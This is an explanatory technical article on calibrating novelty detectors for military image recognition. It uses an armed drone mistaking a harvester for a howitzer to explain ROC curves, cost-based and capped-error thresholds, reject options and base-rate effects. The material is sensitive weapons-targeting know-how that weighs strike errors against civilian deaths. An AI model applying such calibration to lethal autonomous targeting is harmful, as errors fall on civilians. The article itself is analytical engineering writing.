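# Setting the sensitivity of on-board novelty detectors for military missions

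## What the threshold on a novelty detector decides

A novelty detector, which researchers more often call an out-of-distribution detector, is software that scores how much a new input differs from a machine-learning system's training data. Image-recognition systems need one because most cannot decline to answer. A network trained to recognize ten kinds of vehicle may label a haystack as one of them. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) notes that networks often give such answers with high confidence. On a drone, vehicle or weapon, other software may then act on the wrong label.

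A novelty detector gives each input a novelty score, which is higher for less familiar inputs, and flags any input that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the detector more sensitive, so it misses fewer unfamiliar inputs but also flags more of the familiar ones. Raising it has the opposite effect. Which mistake matters more depends on the mission and cannot be determined from the images. Someone has to choose the threshold, and it could be the developers who build the detector, the testers who evaluate it or the commanders who deploy it.

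An image can be unfamiliar for different reasons, so a muddy lens and a new model of truck can both produce a high score. DataEval's *Out of distribution data*, part of the manual for a toolkit used in defence testing, lists corrupted inputs, such as sensor noise, alongside good images of objects from a class absent from the training data.

### One image, from camera to flag

Suppose an armed drone is searching a road for self-propelled howitzers, and a combine harvester comes into view. Drones that select targets with an on-board computer are already in use. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), a Russian Molniya drone carrying an Nvidia Jetson Orin module chose its own target on 6 July and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

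An object detector first draws a box around each apparent object in the image and assigns it a class from a fixed list, with a confidence usually between 0 and 1. It then discards any box whose confidence is below a cut-off, which is separate from the novelty detector's threshold. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a study of unfamiliar objects in object detection, describes two possible errors with an object from outside the list. The detector may give it a known class with confidence above the cut-off, or miss it. A missed object has no box, so a novelty detector that works on boxes never scores it, whatever the threshold. Suppose the harvester does get a box and is classified as a howitzer with confidence 0.96.

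The novelty detector then scores the box. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by US Navy and Air Force researchers, uses a common method. Just before its final layer, a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers (256 here), and images that the network treats alike get similar lists. The method rescales the new image's list, as a vector, to a standard length. The score is its distance from the nearest neighbour in a reference set of familiar images. Lee and colleagues instead measure the distance to an average for each known class. They then rank the result only against familiar boxes that are similar in size and touch the edge of the picture in the same way, since size and edge contact affect the score even for familiar objects.

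Finally, the detector compares the score with the threshold. If the harvester scores 1.7 and the threshold is 1.5, the detector flags it. If the threshold is 2.0, the detector doesn't flag it, and the label "howitzer" goes to whatever software or person acts next.

Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025), in *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection*, ran a detector for drone cameras, with a check for unfamiliar objects, at 27 frames a second. At that rate, an object that stays in view for a minute gets about 1,600 scores. They used a data-centre graphics card, so a small drone might manage fewer.

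### Why the classifier's confidence is not enough

The harvester's 0.96 looks as if it ought to count for something. It answers a narrower question, though: which of the known classes fits best, supposing that one of them does. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that has learned only trucks and cars. It may confidently call a dog a truck if the features that separate trucks from cars happen to turn up in the dog. The figure of 0.96 itself comes from a real case, a giraffe that the object detector used by Lee and colleagues labelled a horse. Their novelty measure gave the giraffe 0.002 and a real horse 0.92. (It runs from 0 to 1 and counts the other way round, so that a low value means unfamiliar.)

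A classifier can also be unsure about a familiar picture simply because the picture contains several things at once. Li and colleagues found that confidence-type scores were not much better than chance at distinguishing such pictures from new ones. When they tested 14 networks with the cut-off set so that 95% of familiar images passed, on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too.

Confidence still carries some information. Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, cite earlier work in which strong classifiers rejected unfamiliar objects well on confidence alone, and their own method multiplies the confidence by the output of a second network. Distance scores can miss some unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested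 it on dogs. A distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images hardly better than chance, because the training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. In the same way, the detector could accept a harvester as familiar if it shared the features the network uses to recognise a howitzer. Lee and colleagues try to reduce the problem by taking their measurements from an earlier layer, before the parts of the network that serve only the known classes.

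### Two errors and the curve between them

A missed novelty is an unfamiliar input that the detector does not flag. A nuisance alert is a flag on a familiar input. Each threshold produces a rate of missed novelties and a rate of nuisance alerts, and this pair of rates is its operating point.

In a toy model from Lee and colleagues, the scores of familiar objects follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of unfamiliar objects follow the same curve shifted up by 2. Four thresholds give the following results.

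| Threshold | Nuisance alerts per 1,000 familiar objects | Missed novelties per 1,000 unfamiliar objects | Unfamiliar objects caught per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 309 | 67 | 933 |
| 1.0 | 159 | 159 | 841 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 309 | 691 |
| 2.0 | 23 | 500 | 500 |

Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 prevents 136 nuisance alerts per thousand familiar objects but causes the detector to miss another 341 of every thousand unfamiliar ones. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on the base rate, the share of inputs on a mission that are unfamiliar. If the drone passes hundreds of known vehicles for every strange one, the nuisance-alert rate largely determines how many alerts the crew sees.

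The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unfamiliar objects caught against the share of familiar objects flagged, for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, but raising the curve itself requires a better score. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar object scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The area is 0.5 for random guessing, 1 for perfect separation, and 0.92 for the model in the table.

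The same toy model shows what adjusting the threshold cannot fix. If being small adds 10 points to an object's score and a single threshold applies to all sizes, the area falls from 0.92 to 0.71. When that threshold passes 95% of familiar objects overall, about one in ten small familiar objects sets off a nuisance alert, no large familiar object does, and practically every large unfamiliar object passes without an alert. A different single threshold would only trade nuisance alerts for missed objects, or the reverse. Ranking each object against others of its own size restores the area to 0.92.

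Cuellar and colleagues drew ROC curves from a US Army collection of infrared pictures. The area under the curve was 0.90 when seven vehicle types were the familiar classes and a pickup, an SUV, a T-72 tank and a ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun were the unfamiliar ones. It was 0.79 when tracked vehicles were familiar and wheeled vehicles unfamiliar, and 0.87 when the roles were reversed. A ROC curve therefore depends on which classes are familiar and which are unfamiliar, as well as on the detector, so a curve measured with pickups as the unfamiliar class is little guide to how well the detector would flag harvesters.

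Cuellar and colleagues call the threshold an operational parameter, which the end user can adjust to the needs and risk tolerance of the application. They use "false alarm" to mean an unknown object that the system accepts as known. This is a missed novelty, the opposite of a nuisance alert, so anyone who sets a threshold from a published "false alarm rate" has to check which error the rate measures.

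### What the flag sets off

The table gives the number of nuisance alerts, but the harm each one does depends on what happens after a flag. The simplest response is to discard the detection. Sightline Intelligence, which makes video-processing hardware and software for target tracking and surveillance, added such a filter in its Software Release 3.10.2. The release also brought the company's target-recognition software to its low-power 17xx processors, which suit small drones. The company calls the filter out-of-distribution classification, "a secondary validation layer" that removes objects that do not match the trained model. Defense Advancement, a trade outlet, likewise wrote of rejecting detections that the software should not classify. According to *Sightline Intelligence demonstrates OOD Classification for automated object detection* (Unmanned Systems Technology, January 2026), the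 filter is meant to cut false positives, which waste time and reduce trust. Neither outlet's account of the release mentions calling a person to look at a flagged detection.

When the action is to discard, a nuisance alert removes a real howitzer, of a type the system knows, from the results. Nobody learns of the missed target or threat, so such losses are hard to count afterwards. Discarding can do harm even when the flag is correct. Loukovitis and colleagues point out that a drone in flight must steer round unknown objects but can safely ignore background clutter, so a filter that deletes everything unfamiliar could delete an obstacle. Deleting the harvester from a target list, however, is the desired result.

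The flag can instead go to a human operator. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list a request for an operator to intervene among the possible responses to an alert. The flag can also simply inform the operator. Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, worked on a classifier for ships in satellite images, where the novelty result lets an operator know whether to believe the classification. With either approach, a nuisance alert takes up the operator's attention, for example to confirm that a howitzer is a howitzer. One such interruption is brief, but at the table's threshold of 1.5 and 27 frames a second, a single familiar vehicle in view would produce nearly two flags a second if every frame counted separately, so designers would have to combine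 frames before alerting anyone. Involving an operator also requires a working radio link and a person with time to answer.

A third possibility is to stop the task. Hodge and colleagues describe a safe fallback with reduced performance. For an armed drone, that might mean breaking off the attack and circling, or flying home. A nuisance alert can then waste the sortie, leaving the howitzer on the road, the fuel spent, and the troops who were counting on the strike without it. A threshold of 0.5 might be bearable when a flag only prompts a second look, but if every flag stops the task, the same threshold would end the mission at almost one in three familiar objects.

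A missed novelty has much the same consequences under all of these arrangements, because without a flag none of the actions takes place and the drone goes on treating the harvester as a howitzer. Changing the action therefore mainly changes the consequences of a false alarm. Anyone who changes the action should reassess the threshold.

The two error rates also don't show how many flags are unnecessary because the network classifies the novel input correctly. Rainey and colleagues trained networks to recognise vehicles in simulated radar images with heavy noise added, then tested them on simulated images without the noise. They used a threshold that about 1% of the familiar images exceed. For one network, 1,238 of the 1,345 clean images (92%) were flagged, but the network had classified about 92% of those flagged images correctly. Discarding every flagged image would have lost more than 1,100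 correct classifications.

On a small set of 114 real radar images taken from a much steeper angle, the detector flagged 88% and 96% of the images for two other networks. The first network classified 25% of its flagged images correctly and the second 80%. At least with this scoring method, a flag was therefore a poor guide to whether the classifier was wrong. Rainey and colleagues say that how much loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the end user's operational requirements. Hodge and colleagues agree that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, but add that the safety evidence no longer covers it, because that evidence assumes a defined set of conditions. Kitware (2024), a software company that has worked on detecting new kinds of ships and trucks, separates the "target novelties" that users want to find from the "nuisance novelties" that they would rather the system handled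 without disruption, a distinction that requires knowing what the user is looking for.

### Who knows what

A short formula gives the best threshold from the detector's ROC curve, the base rate and how bad each of the two errors is, but different people know these facts. Developers know what is in the training data and how the detector scores it, which is usually enough to set a default threshold from the scores of familiar inputs. Testers, who should be independent of the developers in the process that Hodge and colleagues describe, know how often the detector errs on inputs the developers did not choose. Commanders know the purpose of the mission, what is likely to be on the road that day, and how bad a wasted sortie or a wrong strike would be.

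In Unmanned Systems Technology's *Machine learning performance system design for defense applications*, Sightline says that mission requirements should determine the balance between false positives and missed detections, which suggests that the commander should set the threshold. But a commander who knows that the harvest has started may not know whether the training data included any harvesters, and the developer who does know is unlikely to hear about the harvest.

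## Calculating a threshold from the mission's costs

The formula for the best threshold comes from statistical decision theory, and its derivation takes only a few lines.

### The expected-cost rule

Among all the inputs on a mission that receive about the same novelty score, say 1.5, some are familiar and some are not. The detector has to treat them alike because it decides from the score alone. If it flags them, the familiar ones become nuisance alerts, and if it doesn't, the unfamiliar ones become missed novelties.

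The number of unfamiliar inputs in the group is proportional to the base rate multiplied by how often unfamiliar inputs get this score. The number of familiar ones is proportional to (1 − base rate) multiplied by how often familiar inputs get it. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

base rate × unfamiliar frequency × cost of a miss > (1 − base rate) × familiar frequency × cost of a nuisance alert.

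Rearranging gives the rule. Flag when

unfamiliar frequency / familiar frequency > [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [cost of a nuisance alert / cost of a miss].

The left side is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 5 means unfamiliar inputs produce this score five times as often as familiar ones. With a base rate of 2%, there are 49 familiar inputs for each unfamiliar one, so if both errors are equally harmful, a flag is worthwhile only when the ratio exceeds 49. If a miss is 49 times as harmful as a nuisance alert, any ratio above 1 is enough.

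In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, written for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Ralston (1999) derived the same kind of rule for air defence, where an unknown aircraft must be identified as friendly or hostile. Ralston pointed out that the right side of the rule depends only on the costs and on how often each kind of aircraft turns up, while the quality of the sensors affects only the left side, so different people can supply the two sides. Ralston expected intelligence staff to estimate the mix of aircraft before the battle and commanders to supply the costs. Some of the factors behind those costs could be quantified, but Ralston doubted that anyone could avoid "subjective command judgments" completely.

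Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold, so a commander only has to say how many nuisance alerts would be worth accepting to prevent one wrong strike. The cost of a miss should be net of the cost of a correct flag, as in Franc, Prusa and Paplham's *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023), because even a correct flag uses up an operator's time or ends a sortie.

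The likelihood ratio on the left side is hard to obtain. A threshold on the detector's score is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio only if the ratio consistently rises with the score. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing how unfamiliar inputs score, and no one has a representative sample of unexpected inputs. In practice someone chooses stand-ins, such as pickups to represent harvesters, and the quality of the calculated threshold depends on that choice.

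### A patrol and a strike

The toy model from Lee and colleagues, with its bell curves centred on 0 for familiar scores and 2 for unfamiliar ones, makes the rule easy to apply. The likelihood ratio at a score s is e^(2s − 2), which equals 1 halfway between the curves and grows about sevenfold with each further point. Setting it equal to the right side of the rule and solving for s gives

threshold = 1 + ½ ln([(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [cost of a nuisance alert / cost of a miss]).

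Suppose a drone passes 1,000 vehicles on a road, of which 980 are familiar and 20 (2%) are unfamiliar. The software combines all the frames of a vehicle into a single score, so each vehicle counts once. When the software flags a vehicle, it sends the picture to an operator, who looks at it for a few seconds.

If the detector misses a harvester on a patrol, a report wrongly lists a howitzer, which the commander considers as bad as 20 nuisance alerts. The right side of the rule is then 49/20, or 2.45, and the threshold is 1.45. On a strike, the same miss may kill the harvester's driver, which the commander considers as bad as 500 nuisance alerts. The right side falls to 49/500, or 0.098, and the threshold falls to −0.16. The table gives costs in nuisance alerts.

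| Per 1,000 vehicles | Patrol | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.45 | −0.16 |
| Nuisance alerts | 72 | 553 |
| Missed novelties | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Total cost | 189 | 706 |
| Total cost with the other mission's threshold | 559 | 2,977 |

The detector, the road and the traffic are the same in both columns. Using the patrol's threshold on the strike would quadruple the cost, and using the strike's threshold on the patrol would roughly triple it, so no single factory setting suits both missions.

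The figure of 500 applies when a flag only prompts an operator check. If a flag instead made the drone break off the attack, and a lost sortie were as bad as 50 operator checks, a miss would be only ten times as bad as a nuisance alert. The threshold would rise to 1.79, above the patrol's, and the drone would treat 8 of the 20 strange vehicles as familiar. Few commanders would accept that many misses on a strike, which is a reason to change what a flag does before adjusting the threshold.

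Rough cost estimates are good enough because the formula takes a logarithm. Doubling the cost of a miss lowers the threshold by only 0.35. If the commander on patrol estimates 10 or 40 when the true figure is 20, the total cost rises by 10% or less.

### What a weak detector costs at its best threshold

On the strike, the least-cost threshold flags more than half of the familiar vehicles, and about 97% of the alerts are false. The operator has to look at 572 pictures out of 1,000 and might almost as well look at them all, which would cost 980 and miss nothing. Even at its best setting, the detector saves little more than a quarter of that cost.

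The next table repeats the calculation for detectors that separate the two bell curves by different distances, with each detector set to its best threshold. Without a detector, the lower-cost choice is to flag nothing on the patrol and everything on the strike.

| Distance between the curves | Area under the ROC curve | Cost on patrol | Cost on strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 400 | 980 |
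| 1 | 0.76 | 341 | 970 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 189 | 706 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 28 | 126 |

A detector with an area of 0.76 is almost useless for the strike, since its best threshold flags about 97% of all vehicles. Cuellar and colleagues measured an area not much higher, 0.79, with wheeled vehicles as the novelty. But doubling the distance from 2 to 4 cuts the cost of the strike by more than four-fifths, which no change of threshold could do.

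Collecting more evidence about each vehicle is one way to increase the distance. Averaging four independent scores would double it. In Ralston's example, which uses invented sensor figures, going from four to seven independent sources of identification reduced the share of friendly aircraft declared hostile from about 1% to 0.2%, while the system still recognised half the hostile ones.

But successive looks by one camera are far from independent. A harvester that resembles a howitzer in one frame will probably resemble one in the next. Turnbaugh's (2009) US Air Force dissertation on radar target recognition, *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, describes an earlier detector for unknown targets that improved with two and five looks but got worse with ten. One explanation was that a target's radar profile changes so much with the viewing angle that averaging many looks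 made even known targets appear unfamiliar.

A detector can also recognise one kind of novelty well and another poorly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors reliably recognised altered sensor readings but had difficulty with delayed readings and with changes in how the craft responded to its controls.

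### When the base rate is wrong

Base rates are guesses about a particular place and day, and they can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. In the following table, the commander expects 2% of vehicles to be unfamiliar, so he or she sets the threshold at 1.45 for the patrol or −0.16 for the strike.

| Mission | True base rate | Best threshold | Cost at best threshold | Cost at the threshold set for 2% |
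|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 0.2% | 2.61 | 34 | 85 |
| Patrol | 20% | 0.20 | 480 | 1,220 |
| Strike | 0.2% | 1.00 | 317 | 578 |
| Strike | 20% | −1.41 | 769 | 1,980 |

A tenfold error moves the best threshold by about 1.2, more than half the distance between the two curves. In three of the four rows, the detector with the wrong setting does worse than no detector. On the patrol with almost no strange vehicles, turning the detector off would cost 40. With 20% strange vehicles, sending every picture to the operator would cost 800 on either mission. Expecting too few strange vehicles is a much worse mistake here than expecting too many. A commander who hears that the harvest has begun should therefore lower the threshold without waiting for a precise count.

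The base rate also affects how likely an alert is to be correct. At the patrol's threshold, about one alert in six is correct if 2% of vehicles are unfamiliar, but only one in fifty if 0.2% are, even though the detector's error rates are the same. Other fields have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) evaluates detectors of prompt injection, which is text that inserts unauthorized instructions into a language model's input. The best detector separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly, but at a fixed threshold the share of its alerts that were correct fell from 89% when one input in ten was an attack to 7% when one in a thousand was. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), on detecting AI-generated images, calculates that if 1% of images were synthetic, nearly nine in ten alerts from a combination of detectors would be false, compared with fewer than half for a rival detector.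 The paper advises users to derive thresholds from their own base rate.

When threats are very rare, the least-cost policy can be never to act. In Ralston's example, 90% of aircraft are friendly, and the evidence for "hostile" has to reach a likelihood ratio of 81. The four sources of evidence can give a combined ratio of up to 270, so the rule can declare some aircraft hostile. If 99% are friendly, which Ralston thought plausible after several days of a successful air campaign, the required ratio rises to 891, and the rule never declares anything hostile. A novelty detector set this way would have a threshold so high that it flagged nothing. The calculation is correct, but it depends entirely on the 99% estimate, and the detector would give a commander no warning when that estimate went out of date.

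Software can try to estimate the share of unfamiliar inputs during the mission, but the share it flags is a poor estimate because it includes nuisance alerts. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes a cautious alternative for holding nuisance alerts to a chosen rate. Suppose the limit is 5% of familiar inputs, and unfamiliar inputs make up at most 10% of the stream. The method flags no more than the top 4.5% of all scores, with a small allowance for sampling error, so the nuisance-alert rate would stay within 5% even if every flagged input were familiar. However, if 10% of the inputs were unfamiliar, the method could catch fewer than half of them.

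### Capping an error instead of pricing it

Sometimes nobody can state the costs. Franc and colleagues observe that they often come in different physical units. A wasted flight hour and a farmer's death, for example, have no common unit. The usual alternative is to limit one error rate and minimise the other. This is called the Neyman–Pearson criterion, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who published the underlying result in 1933.

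Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that a detector that thresholds the likelihood ratio catches the largest possible share of unfamiliar inputs at every nuisance-alert rate. The best detector therefore uses this ratio whether the user caps one type of error or weighs the costs of both, and only the threshold's value differs.

With the bell curves above, limiting nuisance alerts to 5% puts the threshold at 1.64, and the detector misses 36% of unfamiliar vehicles. Limiting misses to 1% instead puts the threshold at −0.33, and the detector flags 63% of familiar vehicles. The method appeals to developers because neither calculation uses costs or base rates, which they don't know.

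However, a cap still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a nuisance alert. If 2% of vehicles are unfamiliar, the 5% limit on nuisance alerts is the right choice only for someone who thinks a miss is about 13 times as bad as a nuisance alert. The 1% limit on misses implies a ratio of about 700, or about 7,000 if the base rate is 0.2%. Someone who picks 5% because it is customary has therefore made a judgment about the mission, probably without noticing. Calculating the implied ratio takes one line of arithmetic and lets the commander decide whether to accept it.

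It may be impossible to meet limits on both error rates at once. With the same curves, no threshold keeps both rates below 5%. Franc and colleagues tested several scoring methods on synthetic data, requiring each to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. One method, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, could not meet both requirements at any setting.

If the costs are known but the base rate is not, a commander can prepare for the worst one. This is the minimax criterion. At any fixed threshold, the expected cost changes in a straight line as the base rate goes from 0 to 1, so the worst case is always at one end: either every input is familiar or every input is strange. The threshold that minimises the worst case is the one at which both ends cost the same, that is, where

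nuisance-alert rate × cost of a nuisance alert = miss rate × cost of a miss.

For the patrol, minimax gives a threshold of 0.03 and an expected cost of 488 per 1,000 vehicles, whatever the base rate. For the strike, it gives a threshold of −0.94 and an expected cost of 826. If the base rate really is 2%, thresholds set for that rate would reduce the patrol's cost to 189 and the strike's to 706. But if 20% of the vehicles turned out to be strange, the strike's cost with that threshold would be 1,980. Minimax therefore makes more sense when the cost assigned to a miss is very high. However, it also covers base rates that no one believes in. A commander who is sure that the rate lies between 1% and 5% can do better by guarding only against that range.

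### Withholding a label

The cost rule is closely related to the reject option, which lets a classifier abstain. C. K. Chow set out the optimum rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, naming it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the classifier should abstain whenever 1 − p is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a two-class case with c = 0.2. The classifier names the first class if its probability is above 0.8, names the second if it is below 0.2, and otherwise abstains.

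Chow's rule relies on the classifier's confidence, so it easily accepts the harvester labelled "howitzer" with confidence 0.96. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives two extreme cases of how the rule can fail once unfamiliar inputs appear. In one, the classifier is evenly split between the known classes, and Chow's rule rejects every input although the best policy is to accept them all. In the other, the rule accepts every input when it should reject them all.

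Franc and colleagues combine the two kinds of doubt in one rule. It adds the expected cost of a wrong label to a novelty term, which is the likelihood ratio multiplied by the net cost of a miss and by base rate / (1 − base rate). The system rejects the input if the sum exceeds the cost of a nuisance alert. When the base rate is zero, the novelty term is zero, which leaves Chow's rule.

Suppose that on the patrol a wrong label on a familiar vehicle costs as much as 10 nuisance alerts, and a vehicle has a classifier confidence of 0.96 and a novelty score of 1.2. The classifier's uncertainty contributes 0.40 and the novelty contributes 0.61. Neither is enough to justify a flag alone, but together they come to 1.01, just over the cost of one nuisance alert, so the system flags the vehicle. A detector that used only the novelty score would not have flagged it, because 1.2 is below the patrol's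 threshold of 1.45.

Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are exact. Turnbaugh cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that when the probabilities are only estimates, a separate threshold for each class can do better than a single threshold.

Laine and Bauer (2008), in *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*, brought the reject option to automatic target recognition (ATR) without requiring cost estimates. They argued that the cost of confusing hostile targets with friendly vehicles may be high but is difficult to quantify. Their method has two kinds of adjustable setting, the ordinary threshold between labels and the width of a band around it within which the system makes no declaration. With a threshold of 0.5 and a band extending 0.2 to either side, for example, the system would not label anything that scored between 0.3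 and 0.7. An optimiser searches for the combination that performs best, taking into account the time needed to reach a decision, within limits the decision-maker has set. They tested the method on two channels of radar data from ten ground targets.

The limits apply to two measures of accuracy. *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* (Laine, 2005), the dissertation behind the method, attributes the first to engineers and the second to warfighters. They are the share of hostile vehicles that the system labels hostile, and the probability that a vehicle labeled hostile really is. The second measure depends on the base rate, so the method still requires an estimate of the mix of vehicles, although it does not require explicit costs. Laine found that the results were sensitive to that mix, to the acceptable error rates and to the maximum share of targets that the system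 could decline to label.

Turnbaugh extended the approach to targets outside the system's library, which makes it a form of novelty detection. The framework can set one limit on "critical" errors, which confuse hostile vehicles with friendly or neutral ones, and another on mistakes about the type of vehicle within each group. It can also set minimum rates for declarations and for recognising targets outside the library. One experiment required critical errors below 10%, other errors below 20% and a true-positive rate above 85%.

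The minimum rate for declarations matters because a system can satisfy almost any cap on errors by rarely making a declaration. Ralston warned in 1999 that mediocre sensors can keep both kinds of misidentification below 1%, but that they then often give no identification. With the bell curves used here, keeping both errors to 1% leaves 62% of vehicles without a decision. Someone then has to look at those vehicles or act without knowing what they are, and the commander again has to judge how serious the consequences are.

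### Re-pricing the threshold as the stakes rise

Each of these methods produces a threshold for one set of circumstances. In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) argues that a system is badly built if its threshold cannot change as the potential loss changes. The paper concerns narrow, specialised systems that handle most tasks themselves and escalate the rest, for instance to a person. Qian derives the familiar rule that the threshold depends on the losses from a false alarm and from a miss, and concludes that it is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". When the potential loss grows, the same detector has to move along its ROC curve and escalate more often.

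The patrol and strike examples support the argument that the threshold must be adjustable. If a drone finishes a patrol and receives orders to attack, the cost of a miss rises from 20 to 500 and the best threshold drops by 1.61. If the threshold were sealed, the drone would attack with the patrol's miss rate of 29%, when the least-cost rate is 1.5%. But the argument doesn't settle who should adjust the threshold, how far, or whether someone under fire will choose sensible costs.

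Qian is also wary of relying on the base rate, because past records are least reliable for rare disasters. The expected loss from misses is the product of the base rate, the miss rate and the loss from each miss. Because the base rate is so uncertain, Qian recommends reducing the other two, with a better detector and a firm limit on the damage one mistake can do. For a drone, such a limit might be a smaller warhead or a ban on attacks near houses. Either would reduce the loss from each miss, and so permit a higher threshold with fewer nuisance alerts.

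The detector's performance also depends on where it gets its information. Qian cites a 2016 result by Cortes and colleagues that, when the decision-making system belongs to a restricted class of models, a threshold on that system's own confidence does not give the best region for rejecting inputs, so the detector has to be a separate function. Qian then proves a stronger result for a detector that receives only the same simplified view of the world as the system it monitors. If a safe case and a fatal one look identical in that view, the detector accepts both at the same rate.

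Passing a real howitzer is safe for the drone's detector, but passing a harvester that the network represents in the same way is fatal. If a threshold passes 90% of such howitzers, it also passes 90% of such harvesters, and it can stop every harvester only by stopping every howitzer. Setting a higher penalty for a miss cannot separate them. The dogs that Li and colleagues could hardly separate from familiar images are close to this case. Measurements from an earlier layer of the network, like those of Lee and colleagues, may partly distinguish the two. A second sensor that responds to something else, such as the heat of a recently fired gun, could distinguish them better.

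## How developers set the default

The cost formula requires a base rate and a cost ratio, and a company that builds one detector for many customers rarely has either. It does have plenty of familiar images, so developers set most default thresholds using those alone.

### A percentile of familiar scores

The developer sets aside familiar images that the network has not trained on, scores them and sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores, usually the 95th. With 1,000 images, the threshold goes just above the 950th lowest score, so 50 images exceed it. If the familiar objects on a mission look like the ones in the set-aside images, about 5% of them will set off nuisance alerts.

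The calculation uses no unfamiliar images, so it cannot guarantee how many novelties the detector will catch. In the toy model from the earlier sections, the 95th percentile gives a threshold of 1.64, and the detector misses 36% of unfamiliar vehicles. With the same threshold, it would miss 1% of them if their scores centred on 4 instead of 2, and 74% if they centred on 1.

*Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a tutorial for the defence-testing toolkit DataEval, has a worked example in which the handwritten digits 0 to 7 are familiar and 8 and 9 are unfamiliar. Every threshold is set at the 95th percentile. Two of the six methods measure the distance to the nearest training images. The other four use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and is expected to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Two of those four also check how unusual the compressed version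 is.

| Method | Familiar digits accepted | Unseen digits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, by angle | 95.2% | 37.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, by straight-line distance | 95.8% | 21.8% |
| Autoencoder | 92.7% | 27.4% |
| Autoencoder with density check | 94.3% | 16.3% |
| Variational autoencoder with density check | 94.7% | 14.9% |
| Variational autoencoder | 93.9% | 4.8% |

The middle column stays near 95% because the method fixes it there. The last column varies almost eightfold. The plain variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a range of values instead of a single point, flagged 6.1% of the familiar digits and only 4.8% of the new ones, so flagging at random would have worked slightly better.

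According to DataEval, these are generic networks after only three passes through the training data, and proper training could change the ranking. The kind of novelty mattered as much as the method. With the same thresholds, the six detectors flagged 86% to 100% of a set of shrunken grey photographs, but 5% to 87% of familiar digits turned on their sides.

The ordinary autoencoder's nuisance-alert rate, 7.3%, is further above 5% than chance would normally explain with 1,000 test images. The tutorial sets the threshold using the images that trained the network, which a network usually reconstructs a little better than new ones. This is probably why the threshold was too low. Calibrating on separate images avoids the problem.

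Fully trained detectors have the same weakness with misses. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) compared two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They set both to give nuisance alerts on 5% of familiar images. One missed 4% of the images from a general photograph collection, 11% of those from a collection of scenes and 51% of pictures of house numbers. The other missed 14%, 5% and 5% respectively. Which detector was better therefore depended on the type of novel image. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues objected to the common practice of choosing a new threshold for each set of test novelties, since a deployed detector needs its threshold before anyone knows what it will encounter.

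The 95% figure comes from benchmarking, where researchers use it to compare detectors at the same nuisance-alert rate. The 2025 paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* still reports misses at this setting and calls the measure particularly relevant to safety-critical uses. That is fair for comparing detectors, but it doesn't make a 5% nuisance-alert rate right for a particular mission.

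### Not-in-library thresholds

Military researchers were setting thresholds from the scores of familiar objects well before the current detectors existed. Thompson's (2006) thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Verification of a Decision Level Fusion Algorithm Using a Proven ATR System*, used a radar system that compared each image with stored templates of four vehicles: a BRDM-2 scout car, a BTR-70 troop carrier, a T-72 tank and a ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun. The system always named the best match, so Thompson added a later step that declared a vehicle "not in library" if its best match score was too low. (A low score meant the vehicle was unfamiliar, the reverse of a novelty score.) Two vehicles without templates, a 2S1 self-propelled howitzer and an M978 fuel truck, served as the novelties.

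Thompson set the threshold at 0.6053, two standard deviations below the mean score. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of scores fall below that point. According to the thesis, Thompson chose this threshold because correctly identifying the vehicles in the library had priority. In a sample table of results, the system wrongly rejected almost none of the known vehicles, but it also rejected only 2.5% of the images of unknown ones, so it labeled nearly every howitzer and fuel truck as some other vehicle.

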